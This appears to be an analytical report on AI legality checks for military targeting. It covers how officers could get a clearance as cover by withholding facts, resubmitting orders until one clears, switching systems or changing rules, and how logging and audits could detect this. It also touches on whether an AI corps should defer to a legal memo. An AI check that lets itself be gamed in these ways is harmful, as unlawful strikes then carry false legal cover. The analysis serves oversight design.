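Suppose a patrol tells Major Ortiz's colonel that a clinic has moved into the warehouse, but he still wants the building destroyed. His staff enter it as "warehouse, no civilians", which matches the old map, and the check finds no breach. He sends Ortiz the order with the clearance attached. She doesn't know about the patrol's report, so she relies on the clearance and fires. The colonel wanted the clearance only as a record to protect himself.

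### Honest reliance and cover

Wanting protection doesn't prove bad faith. Careful officers often get advice in writing, and according to *DOJ drafts legal opinion backing immunity for US troops* (2025), a Reuters report carried by The Star, it is neither rare nor surprising for the US Justice Department to have an opinion protecting troops who follow orders the department considers legal.

A better test is whether a flag would have stopped the officer. Nobody can observe that directly, so an investigator has to ask whether the officer entered the facts she had, whether she ran the check before she made up her mind, whether she stayed within what it cleared, and what she did the last time it flagged one of her orders. The colonel fails on the first question alone, because he had the patrol's message and didn't enter it.

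The hardest case is an officer who doesn't open the drone feed because she suspects it will show an ambulance. A reviewer probably can't distinguish her from an officer who trusted the software too much by looking at the record of a single order. But if she opens the feed for routine orders and not for doubtful ones, automation bias is a poor explanation.

An officer looking for cover has five broad routes:

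- *Incomplete facts.* The description leaves out something that would have produced a flag.
- *Repeated questions.* Someone keeps asking until the answer changes.
- *A changed rule set.* Someone with authority over the software alters its rules, and flags disappear in every headquarters at once.
- *A more permissive system.* The officer takes the question to different software, which is easy on a platform like GenAI.mil that offers several companies' models.
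- *Silence presented as approval.* The check was disconnected or never covered this kind of order, and someone later cites the absence of a flag.

A human signature doesn't stop a clearance from serving as cover for an unlawful act. Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that an operator who approves an AI-generated target profile may contribute only a "nominal input", while the public takes the approval for a real legal assessment. An investigator who finds both a signature and a clearance could likewise conclude that an order was legally assessed twice when nobody had assessed it.

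### The 2002 interrogation memoranda

The best-documented human precedent comes from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The department's ethics office, the Office of Professional Responsibility, describes it in *Investigation into the Office of Legal Counsel's Memoranda* (2009).

On 1 August 2002 the office sent the White House an opinion on the crime of torture. Jay Bybee, who headed the office, signed it, and his deputy John Yoo had drafted most of it. They concluded that torture covered only extreme acts, those causing lasting mental harm or physical pain comparable to that of organ failure or death. They added that applying the torture statute to interrogations under the president's war powers might be unconstitutional, and that necessity or self-defence could excuse an interrogator who violated it. A classified opinion of the same date, addressed to the CIA's acting general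 counsel, dealt with specific techniques. Yoo wrote another opinion for the Pentagon in March 2003.

An interrogator was therefore assured that his conduct wasn't torture, that the statute might not apply if it was, and that he might have a defence if the statute did apply. The ethics investigators found that the flaws in the reasoning consistently favoured a permissive view of the law. A similar pattern in software would be a warning sign. Honest errors should sometimes favour going ahead and sometimes favour refusing, so if nearly all of a check's legal mistakes favour going ahead, an auditor should ask who wrote the rules.

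In December 2003 Jack Goldsmith, who by then headed the office, told the Pentagon to stop relying on the opinion Yoo had written for it. He withdrew the opinion on the crime of torture in June 2004, after someone leaked it to the press. Daniel Levin published a replacement in December 2004. But in May 2005 Steven Bradbury signed two more classified opinions, which found that the CIA's techniques, used singly or together, did not violate the torture statute. The department had publicly abandoned the old reasoning, but the CIA still had its clearance. An army that corrects a bad rule in its legality check should therefore rerun old orders to see whether any answers change.

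The investigators concluded that Yoo and Bybee had committed professional misconduct. Margolis (2010), in *Memorandum of Decision Regarding the Objections to the Findings of Professional Misconduct*, did not uphold that finding. He decided instead that they had shown poor judgement by overstating how certain their conclusions were and giving too little weight to opposing arguments.

Even after being withdrawn, the opinions protected the people who had relied on them. John Rizzo, the CIA lawyer who had received the classified opinion, called such advice a "golden shield", according to Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield*. Eric Holder condemned the CIA programme before he became attorney general in 2009, but once in the post he promised not to prosecute anyone who had acted in good faith and within the scope of the office's guidance.

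Executive Functions offers three explanations. The attorney general can settle the law for the executive branch, and the Office of Legal Counsel exercises that power on his behalf. Under a doctrine called entrapment by estoppel, courts may consider it unfair to punish someone who reasonably relied on an authorised official's assurance. And each administration has a reason to respect its predecessor's opinions, because officials would stop asking for advice if the next government could prosecute them for following it.

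This history shows that a legal clearance can still protect people after the department that issued it has disowned the reasoning, and that lasting protection is what would attract someone looking for cover. The history doesn't establish that interrogators would have refused to act without the opinions.

### What the 2005 Act protects

Congress took a more limited approach in the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005. The relevant section, in FindLaw's *42 U.S.C. § 2000dd-1*, gives US personnel a defence if they did not know that an interrogation practice was unlawful and a person of ordinary sense and understanding would not have known either. Military courts apply a closely similar test to superior orders. Under the section, good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice "should be an important factor, among others" in deciding what an ordinary person would have known. The section does not give anyone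 immunity from prosecution.

The defence also covers only specific practices in detaining and interrogating foreigners whom the president or his designees believe to be linked to international terrorism. Someone must have officially authorised the practice and determined that it was lawful at the time, so an opinion obtained afterwards doesn't qualify. The defence wouldn't help an officer who shelled a clinic, and a court would be unlikely to treat software as "counsel".

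But the section is a good model for an army deciding how much a clearance should count. Honest reliance could be one factor in an officer's favour if she obtained the clearance before acting and stayed within it. It should not count if she withheld facts. The Act also requires the government to provide or pay for a lawyer for people it covers, even when they face a foreign or international court. An army could adopt that part too, since an officer who is sure of having a lawyer has less reason to collect clearances to protect herself.

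### The boat-strike opinion

The Office of Legal Counsel opinion behind the 2025 boat strikes remains secret, and the public knows about it mainly through leaks, testimony and a lawsuit. The administration asked for it in July 2025, before the strikes began, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ memo says US troops safe from prosecution over smuggling boat strikes*. The Intercept (2025) reported that senior military and civilian lawyers were then questioning whether the proposed strikes were legal. Three government officials told The Intercept that the office intended the opinion to shield service members from prosecution.

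WOLA, a Latin America research and advocacy group, dates the memo to 5 September, three days after the strikes that killed the two survivors. If that date is right, nobody could have relied on the finished memo when the campaign began, though lawyers may have already given the same advice orally.

The opinion may also have a factual problem. According to The Independent's summary of New York Times reporting, the justification depends entirely on President Trump's assertions, particularly that the United States and its allies are in an armed conflict with drug cartels. If so, the people who wrote it were in much the same position as a legality check that receives the words "warehouse, no civilians". They could reason correctly from what the White House told them and still approve an unlawful killing.

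The government has described the opinion's authority in different ways. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is suing for the opinion's release and argues that the Pentagon has adopted it as law. The ACLU's *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that General Dan Caine, the country's most senior military officer, testified that commanders were "rigorously following" the opinion. In the same case, the U.S. government (2026) replied that the opinion was only advice to inform the president's decision and did not require him to make one.

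Judge Paul Engelmayer largely sided with the ACLU on this point on 30 September 2026. *Judge orders Trump DOJ to produce boat strikes memo* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that Engelmayer found the Pentagon had in practice run the campaign as if the memo were binding law. He ordered the government to hand over the memo for private review, not public release, while he considered whether the presidential communications privilege protected it. *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses* (Kalmbacher, 2026) reports that the two sides were still arguing over that privilege in late November.

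An army could be tempted to call a clearance from its legality check authoritative when an officer needs defending and merely informational when victims ask to see it. It should choose one description in its regulations before the first strike.

Nobody yet knows whether the opinion will protect the troops. Executive Functions says it would be hard to convict anyone who relied on it, and also predicts mass pardons from Trump. Experts who spoke to The Independent doubted that a later administration or a federal judge would have to accept a "just following orders" defence. The interrogation memoranda support the view that convictions would be hard, but Executive Functions warns that the practice of respecting an earlier government's opinions may not outlast this administration.

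Admiral Bradley also sought advice from his command's top lawyer, Colonel Cara Hamaguchi, before he ordered the second strike, according to *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025). A conscientious commander should ask for advice, so the consultation counts in his favour if he described the survivors accurately and followed her answer, but otherwise it counts for very little. The same is true when a commander consults an AI.

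### The dismissal of the military's top lawyers

On 21 February 2025, more than six months before the first boat strike, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top military lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. *The Duty to Disobey Unlawful Orders*, Moore's opinion piece criticizing the strikes, quotes the law professor Rosa Brooks as saying that people fire such lawyers when they plan to break the law. Brooks is inferring a motive, and the timing alone doesn't connect the dismissals to the strikes, for which the administration requested a legal opinion five months after the dismissals.

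Three days before the dismissals, Trump had signed Executive Order 14215, which makes the president's and attorney general's views on questions of law binding on every executive branch employee. According to Moore, a group of former military lawyers argues that the order can't lawfully restrict the independent advice military lawyers give commanders, because a statute forbids Defense Department officials from interfering with that advice.

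Even after the dismissals, lawyers still serving in the Defense Department disagreed with the justification for the boat strikes and tried to push back, according to press reports cited by Just Security. If every headquarters had instead relied on the same legality check, whoever controlled its rules could have removed that disagreement with one update.

### When the check disagrees with an official memorandum

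A memorandum of the same kind is central to Davidson's scenario, in which General Rennick orders an AI-run corps to secure the Capitol. The memorandum arrives through verified channels and concludes that the Insurrection Act permits the deployment. The AI doubts the reasoning and has no other evidence that anyone has invoked the Act. It also doesn't know that the recently appointed head of the Office of Legal Counsel is an associate of Rennick.

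Verification establishes only who issued the memorandum, not whether the reasoning is sound, the facts are true or the author was independent, and Rennick's corrupt friend could pass it every time. But an AI that overruled government lawyers whenever it disagreed with them would sometimes be wrong, and the people who trained it would gain power over the law that nobody had given them. Davidson leaves open whether the AI should defer to the lawyers.

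The problem is easier if a legality check only warns, because it can report the disagreement to a person. The screen might read: "An official opinion permits this deployment. No proclamation under the Insurrection Act is on file." The Act requires the president to issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse, so any officer could ask to see one. The check should also send the disagreement to a reviewer outside Rennick's command, since he is the person least likely to act on it. The full dilemma remains if the software can block the order.

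Under Executive Order 14215, an American check would probably have to apply the attorney general's reading of the law. It could still show which opinion a clearance depends on and which facts the lawyers assumed in writing it. Government lawyers can disclose this. In a published memo on the US military operation in Venezuela, the Office of Legal Counsel repeatedly conceded how little factual support it had received, according to Just Security. For example, it said it had seen no evidence that Nicolás Maduro was directing drug trafficking towards the United States. An officer can tell from that concession what to ask next, but not from a green tick.

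### Where the comparison with a lawyer fails

A legality check is most like a lawyer in its dependence on the information it is given. A dishonest client can mislead either, and the clearance can then reach people further down the chain of command, like Ortiz, who never saw the question.

A lawyer can do more about it, though. She can ask where the patrol went that morning, notice that the colonel is avoiding the subject, and resign or refuse to sign. She can also lose her licence. The ethics investigation ended mildly for Yoo and Bybee, but it was possible only because a person had signed the advice. If nobody signs the rules in a legality check, an investigation of a bad clearance has no obvious starting point.

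If a lawyer objects to an order, it is awkward for the colonel to ask another. The second lawyer might ask what the first said, and either could later testify that the colonel was looking for someone to approve the order. Software doesn't flag repeated requests unless someone has designed it to track them.

The machine does have advantages over a human lawyer. It won't approve an order to get a good performance review from a general. It can also save every question automatically, whereas the ethics investigators learned that most of Yoo's email records had been deleted and could not be recovered. The email records of Patrick Philbin, another lawyer who worked on the opinions, were missing for July 2002 and the first days of August, when the office finished the opinions.

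A clearance also lacks the legal authority of an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, so it should provide weaker cover. But if officers are reluctant to use the new check, an army's leaders may be tempted to promise that nobody who obeys it will be punished. That promise would unintentionally give an officer looking for cover a strong reason to use it.

### Asking until the answer changes

Suppose the check misses 20 per cent of unlawful orders. If an officer submits the same unlawful order *n* times, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one clearance is

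1 − 0.8ⁿ

If five attempts are independent, a check that flags 80 per cent of unlawful orders on one attempt flags only 33 per cent of them on all five. The other 67 per cent are cleared at least once.

Repeated attempts also change what a clearance means. In the running example, 20 of every 1,000 orders are unlawful and the check wrongly flags 5 per cent of the lawful ones. Suppose every officer who gets a flag resubmits the order until the check clears it.

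| Attempt | Chance that an unlawful order has a clearance by now | Chance that an order first cleared on this attempt is unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 36% | 6% |
| 3 | 49% | 52% |
| 4 | 59% | 95% |
| 5 | 67% | 99.6% |

An order cleared on the third attempt is therefore slightly more likely to be unlawful than lawful, because two false alarms in a row are rare and most orders flagged twice are unlawful. If the record keeps only the final answer, this clearance looks exactly like one given on the first attempt. The display should read "No breach found on attempt 3, after two flags", and anyone who receives the order should see those words too.

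Real attempts are not independent, so the true figures could be higher or lower. If the software always gives the same answer to the same question, asking five times leaves the chance of a clearance at 20 per cent. The chance also depends on how blatant the unlawful order is. Suppose the check never clears the most blatant half of unlawful orders and clears the other half 40 per cent of the time on each attempt. The average chance of a clearance on one attempt is still 20 per cent, but the chance of at least one clearance in five attempts is about 46 per cent.

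An officer who learns from each flag is more likely to get a clearance. If her chance rises from 20 per cent on the first attempt to 30, 40, 50 and then 60, she has a 93 per cent chance of getting one within five attempts. Giving reasons for flags has a drawback, because an explanation that helps an honest officer notice a clinic also helps a dishonest one leave it out of the next attempt. Hiding the reasons would be worse, because honest officers need them far more often. It makes more sense to record what changed between attempts.

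The same dependence affects lawful orders. If an old map causes the AI to flag a lawful order by mistake, the flag will recur on every check until someone corrects the map, so a long run of flags doesn't prove that the order is unlawful. Once an officer supplies a new source with a date on it, the check uses different information and the table no longer applies.

### What the log must contain, and who should hold it

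A log that stores only the final answer protects the wrong people. An investigator needs to reconstruct what the officer knew, what she asked and what she did with the reply. Each entry should therefore contain:

- The full wording of every question and answer, including attempts that the officer abandoned.
- The sources the check used and their dates, with links to the reports and video available to the officer at the time.
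- The version of the software and its rules, the official opinion behind each rule, and the name of the person who approved the latest change.
- Whether the check was working, disconnected or short of information.
- The officer's own answer before and after she saw the result, any override, and the time of the decision and the strike.

The system should group entries by target, not by user. Otherwise, five questions from five members of the same staff will look like five officers each asking once. Each group should also include questions to other approved AI systems about the same target.

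Neither the officer's commander nor the office that writes the rules should hold the only copy. The ethics investigators had to ask the Office of Legal Counsel for its records, and at first received relatively few. A copy of each entry should go immediately to an inspector general or similar body outside the chain of command. A minister may be able to replace such officials overnight, as the dismissal of the military lawyers showed, so a court or the legislature's audit office should hold a second copy. Neither holder should be able to alter an entry without leaving a trace in the other's copy.

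Most resubmissions will be innocent. The good check flags 65 of every 1,000 orders, and 49 of those flags are false. Suppose officers correct and resubmit 25 of the 49 lawful orders, and two other officers resubmit unlawful orders to get cover. A reviewer who investigated all 27 resubmissions would find misconduct in two of them, or 7 per cent. If 22 of the 25 honest officers attached a new source and the two dishonest ones didn't, reviewing only the resubmissions without a new source would leave five cases, including both dishonest ones.

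Other patterns also justify a closer look, although each has an innocent explanation.

| Pattern | Innocent explanation | How a reviewer could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians disappear from the description after a flag | They left the area | Find out who saw them leave |
| The clearance comes after the decision or the strike | The network was down | Compare the connection record with radio messages |
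| The officer turns to another system after a flag | The first one had an old map | See whether she disclosed the first answer |
| Flags fall sharply after a rule change | The old rule caused false alarms | Run past orders through both versions |
| The check is often offline during sensitive operations | The enemy was jamming signals | See whether other equipment in the same place also failed |

The colonel's order would pass all of these tests because he lied once, got a clearance on the first attempt and left no pattern. Reviewers therefore also need to compare a random sample of clean clearances with the intelligence available at the time. If they examine 50 of the 935 cleared orders, they have about a 5 per cent chance of picking his. If he does the same thing once in each of 12 such batches, the chance of catching him at least once rises to nearly half. Reviewers should also examine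 every cleared strike that later produces a credible report of civilian deaths, which would catch him much sooner.

### How secrecy weakens an audit

A classified log can exist for years without anyone outside the operation reading it. The investigators who reviewed the interrogation opinions began asking for documents in 2004 and finished in July 2009. Several witnesses could not speak fully until the investigators got extra security clearances, and for a time the investigators could read Bradbury's 2005 opinions but not keep them. Other witnesses, including the former attorney general John Ashcroft, refused to be interviewed. The Office of Professional Responsibility report became public only in February 2010, more than seven years after the first opinions.

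Congress has had limited success in obtaining the boat-strike opinion. At a hearing in July 2026, Senator Chris Coons asked why the Justice Department had not released it to him and other senior members, even in a classified setting. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, replied that the head of the Office of Legal Counsel had explained the legal basis to them several times, according to a letter from the ACLU (2026) to the court. A briefing lets the lawyers choose what to mention. An auditor of a legality check would have the same problem if the army gave a presentation about the log instead of handing it over.

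Judge Engelmayer's order is a better model. The ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026) says he told the government to explain who had seen the memo and how they had used it. With a log, officials could answer both questions the day someone asks. Auditors should get their security clearances before a war starts, and should have access to the AI's rules as well as the queries put to it. They could then publish the number of overrides, repeated queries and rule changes without revealing targets. These totals wouldn't expose an individual bad strike, but they could show that flags had halved in the month after a new legal opinion.

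If the rule comes from a classified opinion, the officer may also be unable to see why the check cleared her order. She should at least be told that the clearance depends on an opinion she is not allowed to read. She can then ask a legal adviser who has access to it, and an investigator can later see that she could not judge the reasoning herself.

### Would officers stop asking?

Officers might respond to this logging by writing for the investigator instead of thinking about the target, or by keeping their doubts out of the system. Executive Functions makes the same point about human lawyers. If following official advice no longer protects people, they may stop seeking it, and some unlawful acts that a lawyer would have prevented will go ahead.

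The illustrative model suggests that the check could still reduce the number of unlawful orders that go ahead, even if logging made officers use it less. With a good check and alert officers, 2.8 of 20 unlawful orders go ahead. If logging made officers avoid the check for 30 per cent of orders, and they stopped 70 per cent of the unlawful ones among those unaided, about 3.8 would go ahead, compared with 6 if nobody used the check. More would go ahead if officers avoided it mainly for doubtful orders, which seems likely.

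The simplest precaution is to have the AI check every order automatically, so that nobody has to decide whether to ask. Officers will still have questions beforehand, and the army should make it safe to ask them. It could provide a separate practice area for invented examples, unconnected to real targets. For live operations, its rules should say that officers can never be punished for asking a question, admitting doubt or changing their minds. Reviewers could see what officers enter, but the superiors who decide on their promotions shouldn't be able to browse it.

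Making officers' questions to the AI check fully confidential would go too far. A military lawyer who advises on operations normally works for the army, not the individual commander, so officers have no general right to private advice about whom they may attack. An officer who fears prosecution needs her own defence lawyer, and should be able to contact one without the AI check recording it.

An army can test the objection by introducing outside review in randomly chosen brigades while the others only store their logs. It should use seeded orders in both groups and compare how many unlawful ones go ahead. It should also count the questions officers ask the AI about doubtful orders. If those questions fall in the reviewed brigades while phone calls to legal advisers rise by the same amount, officers are just taking their doubts to a person instead, which may be no loss. If both fall and the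 written answers start to look identical, the review is frightening honest officers, and the army should let fewer people read the log.

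## Assign responsibility when the check fails

Suppose Major Ortiz orders her battery to shell the warehouse at 02:14. The check reports no breach, and the shells kill nine patients in the clinic. Investigators later find three faults:

- The check's map was dated 12 March, and the clinic moved in on 4 May.
- In April, headquarters deleted a rule that made the check ask who had last watched a building, because officers complained about false alarms.
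- At 21:40 the evening before, a patrol sent Ortiz a message about stretchers outside the warehouse.

Fixing any one of these failures would probably have saved the patients. A current map would have produced a flag, the deleted rule would have prompted a question if it had been kept, and the patrol's message should have made Ortiz look at the drone feed.

| | What they knew | What they controlled | What they could have done |
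|---|---|---|---|
| Ortiz | The patrol's message, if she read it | The order to fire | Opened the drone feed, or waited |
| The captain on her staff who entered the target | That "warehouse" came from the map | The description the check examined | Searched for recent reports |
| The legal adviser | That headquarters wanted to delete the rule | Her advice on the deletion | Objected in April |
| Headquarters | That the map was old, and that the rule sometimes caught real clinics | The rules and the map updates | Kept the rule until a new map arrived |
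| The developer | That tests without the rule missed improvised clinics | The software and its display | Warned headquarters, and put the map's date on the screen |
| The state | That nobody independent had tested the check | The budget, the law and any inquiry | Required a test before deployment |

Ortiz bears the most responsibility if she read the message and fired without looking. If it was one of 140 that arrived that evening and she never opened it, much of the fault lies with whoever decided that reports of stretchers should arrive like any other message. Headquarters had far more control over the check than she did but had never heard of this warehouse.

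### Is anyone responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. People are normally responsible for what a machine does because they can predict and control it. But a machine that keeps learning in use may act in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have foreseen. Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame them for such acts, and the machine can't be held responsible either.

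Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He considered holding the programmer, the commander or the machine responsible, and rejected each option. The programmer can't predict what a truly autonomous weapon will choose to attack, and she may have warned the army about its limits. The commander doesn't control the choice either, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

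Neither argument fits the warehouse strike well. The check didn't choose the target, and its failure was easy to foresee, because old maps don't show new clinics and software leaves out any question that someone has deleted. The argument would be stronger if a learned model had misjudged proportionality in a way that no test had revealed. Even then, the army would have knowingly risked other people's lives by deploying software whose behavior it couldn't predict.

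Critics of the idea of a responsibility gap argue that responsibility is shared rather than lost. Marcus Schulzke, for example, divides it between developers and the commanders who decide when and how to use a weapon. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller go further and accept that sometimes nobody is to blame. If engineers build a bridge to a sensible safety standard and an extraordinary storm destroys it, they may have done nothing wrong. Simpson and Müller think the same could be true of a weapon that meets a properly set standard. The comparison is harder to accept for a legality check that misses a fifth of unlawful orders, because the people being shelled had no say in that standard.

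Shared responsibility can also weaken everyone's reason to take care. In the first example of moral hazard, an hour's review was worth 10 units to an officer who expected to bear the whole penalty, and the work was a burden of 3. If six parties expect to split that penalty equally, the hour is worth less than 2 to each of them, so nobody does it. An army should therefore hold each party fully answerable for its own task. Ortiz's failure to read a message doesn't make the headquarters' decision to delete the rule any less careless.

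Criminal law can still leave a gap. Suppose Ortiz never saw the message, the captain followed the standard procedure, the lawyer thought the false alarms were dangerous too, and the developer warned headquarters in writing. Nine patients are dead and several people made small mistakes, but probably none of those people had the intent or knowledge that most war crimes require. Scharf and Bazzy mention the usual name for this, the "problem of many hands". The army can still discipline people for neglect, and the state can compensate the families.

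### Why blame can move down as well as away

Officers may blame the software when a check fails, but they may also be made to take the blame for the software's failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described this second problem in 2019 as a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human nearest to a failed system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

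One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes. Elish stressed that automation had left them little practice in flying by hand and then returned control to them at the worst moment.

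Ortiz is in a similar position. Her approval is recorded with her name and the time, while the decision to delete the rule may be recorded only in one line of the minutes of an April meeting. Headquarters will probably appoint the investigator too. The judgement-first form and the detailed log could make this worse, because they record so much about her. An investigator who has three pages on Ortiz's reasoning and nothing on the rule change will write mostly about Ortiz.

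Ortiz and headquarters can each blame the other for the strike. Ortiz's lawyer says the official system cleared the target, and headquarters replies that Ortiz had the patrol's message. Both statements are true, but both leave out the rule change.

In a chapter on military teams of humans and AI, Devitt (2022) writes that people often blame civilian deaths on "bad apples", who kill deliberately, or "mad apples", who have lost the ability to judge. She adds "cooked apples", good soldiers whom the military has placed in an impossible position. She expects society to punish these operators and largely spare the people who create, deploy and maintain the decision systems.

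Devitt holds that a person deserves moral blame only if she understood the situation, could intervene and had real control over her decision. Misinformation excuses her unless her own actions kept her from finding out the truth. Ortiz could certainly have stopped the strike, so what matters most is whether she understood the situation. The clearance misinformed her, but if she saw the patrol's message and chose not to open the drone feed, she helped keep herself ignorant. She would be much closer to what Devitt calls a "cooked apple" if headquarters had given her 60 orders to approve that night.

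Devitt also draws on Neta Crawford's distinction between genuine accidents and *systemic* collateral damage, which comes from an institution's rules, procedures and training. Militaries often describe systemic damage as accidental. If the deleted rule would have caught three other improvised clinics that spring, the warehouse strike was at least partly systemic. Investigators can test this by running that spring's orders through the old rule.

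Operators don't always take the blame, however. After a US aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 personnel, including a general. It disciplined nobody for the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which killed ten civilians. Scharf and Bazzy attribute that strike to over-reliance on data. Who runs the investigation may affect the outcome more than the technology does.

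### Whom do people blame?

Arkin's project on armed robots included one of the earliest surveys on this question. Lilia Moshkina and Arkin, then both at Georgia Tech, asked people online who would be responsible if a robot killed someone by mistake, and 430 completed the survey. Moshkina and Arkin distinguished a robot that acted as an extension of a soldier from one that made its own decisions. Their statistical analysis covered the robotics researchers who took part. These researchers held the soldier most responsible for mistakes by a robot under the soldier's control, and they blamed the designer about 31 per cent less for those mistakes than for mistakes by an autonomous robot.

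A legality check leaves the decision with the officer, so it is closer to the robot that acts as an extension of a soldier. That suggests most people would blame Ortiz before the developer. But the respondents judged short descriptions of imaginary robots, and robotics researchers may judge robot designers differently from other people.

Later experiments show that blame depends on who made the mistake and who kept control. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about crashes involving cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one of them made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. Both the human and the machine made mistakes in the warehouse strike, so the result supports Elish's prediction.

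*Hiding Behind Machines* reports a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers escaped blame more easily when they delegated a harmful task to a machine than to a person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, by contrast, reports that people held a human more responsible when the human's teammate was an AI. The difference may depend on how much of the task the human handed over. If so, an officer would be blamed less for letting software decide but more for using it as an adviser.

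An experiment on medical malpractice comes closest to testing how jurors would treat a clearance. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a story in which an AI advised a doctor on a drug dose, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. When the AI recommended the standard dose, people judged a doctor who accepted the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice gave doctors no similar protection.

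A clearance could therefore help Ortiz most if shelling the warehouse also looked like normal practice. The comparison is rough because the doctors in the story received no message about stretchers, and because the participants read only a short scenario, while a court martial hears days of legal instructions and argument.

Some people will blame the software. In studies that Bertram Malle and colleagues published in 2019, a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI had to decide whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound and risk killing a child. Of the participants, 72 per cent were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI and 51 per cent about the drone. They applied the same standards to all three but assigned blame differently, apparently because they pictured only the human as part of a chain of command. An army can't discipline its software, so if the public blames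 "the AI", the people involved may face no consequences.

An army could run its own test by giving military lawyers and officers the warehouse case file, with the April minutes included in only some copies, chosen at random. If readers without the minutes blame Ortiz far more, the army should require investigators in every case to examine rule changes before making a finding about an individual.

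### Could the law treat the software as a subordinate?

Scharf and Bazzy want courts to hold people responsible for AI under existing law. Their first proposal treats a decision-support system as a "digital subordinate" of the people who use and shape it. Commanders must train their subordinates, intervene to prevent violations and discipline offenders. For AI, training means designing, testing and updating the system properly, and intervening means monitoring it and being able to stop it. Any punishment would fall on humans. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, each with authority over a different part of the system.

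The comparison is useful as a standard of care. A sensible commander wouldn't accept a new lieutenant's assurance that a building was empty without asking how he knew, and Ortiz should question the check's map at least as closely. Scharf and Bazzy stress that commanders have a duty to seek out information and may not rely unreasonably on what subordinates tell them.

Treating the AI as a subordinate poses a serious problem in criminal law, because command responsibility makes a superior answer for crimes that her forces commit. Scharf and Bazzy accept that these systems aren't sentient and have no intent of their own, so it is hard to see what crime the subordinate has committed. The problem is worse for a legality check, which gave bad advice but didn't carry out an attack. Effective control is another obstacle, because the developer shaped the software but could not have stopped Ortiz at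 02:14.

Scharf and Bazzy's second proposal treats the AI as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the humans as accessories. They rely on the International Criminal Court's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. The judges found that he had helped supply weapons to the attackers of the village of Bogoro, knowing what they intended, but not that he had carried out the attack himself. Scharf and Bazzy think a developer or commander who knowingly contributes to a dangerous targeting system could be liable in a similar way.

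Katanga helped a group that meant to commit crimes, whereas nobody in the warehouse case meant to attack a clinic. The judges used Article 25(3)(d) of the Rome Statute, which requires a group with a common purpose and a contributor who either wants to further the group's criminal activity or knows that the group intends the crime. Knowing that software sometimes makes mistakes is different from knowing that a group intends a crime. Scharf and Bazzy would accept awareness of a substantial risk, but judges at the court have read the Statute's general rule on intent and knowledge more strictly.

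They also argue that accessory liability would remove the incentive for developers to stay ignorant of how their systems work. That is doubtful if liability depends on knowledge, since an ignorant developer would still be safer from liability than a well-informed one. In one passage they extend liability to people who "should have known", which would solve the problem but goes beyond what the provision says.

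Scharf and Bazzy's case against *strict liability*, which would convict people without proof of fault, is stronger. International criminal law punishes people for grave moral wrongs, so removing fault would change what a conviction means. Strict liability would also need a new treaty and an amendment to the Rome Statute, and they see little chance of either. They worry that reopening the Geneva Conventions could weaken the conventions.

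Their article points out that, whatever theory a court adopts, investigators may be unable to reconstruct what the software did if it has changed since the strike. Logging the version number won't solve this unless the army also keeps a working copy of each version, so that an investigator can run Ortiz's order through the same software again.

### What can reach the developer?

The simplest way for an army to hold the developer responsible is through the contract. The army can set a maximum error rate and require prompt reports of known faults, access for auditors and a visible date on every map. If the developer then left the date off the screen, the army could demand repairs or damages. But the army would have little basis for a claim about the rule it deleted itself, and the patients' families are not parties to the contract.

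*Product liability* law can let an injured person claim compensation from the maker of a defective product without proving carelessness. American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. The European Union's revised directive counts software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Claims over military software face further obstacles, especially in the United States.

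The most important is the *government contractor defence*, which the US Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988. A Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea, and the co-pilot drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The court held that the maker of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

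- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment met them.
- The maker warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The developer of Ortiz's check would have a strong defence for the deleted rule. Headquarters specified the change precisely, the software did what headquarters wanted, and the developer disclosed the test results. This seems fair, since the decision belonged to headquarters. The developer would lose the defence if it had hidden those results. It might also lose the defence for the missing date if the specification said only that the check must "apply the law of war", because the developer would then have chosen the design of the screen itself.

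An exception in US law also protects the government from suits over combat activities in wartime. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of some victims sued the US government and companies involved in the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court relied on that exception to reject the claims in 1992. Foreign families who sued over a failed legality check would probably face the same argument.

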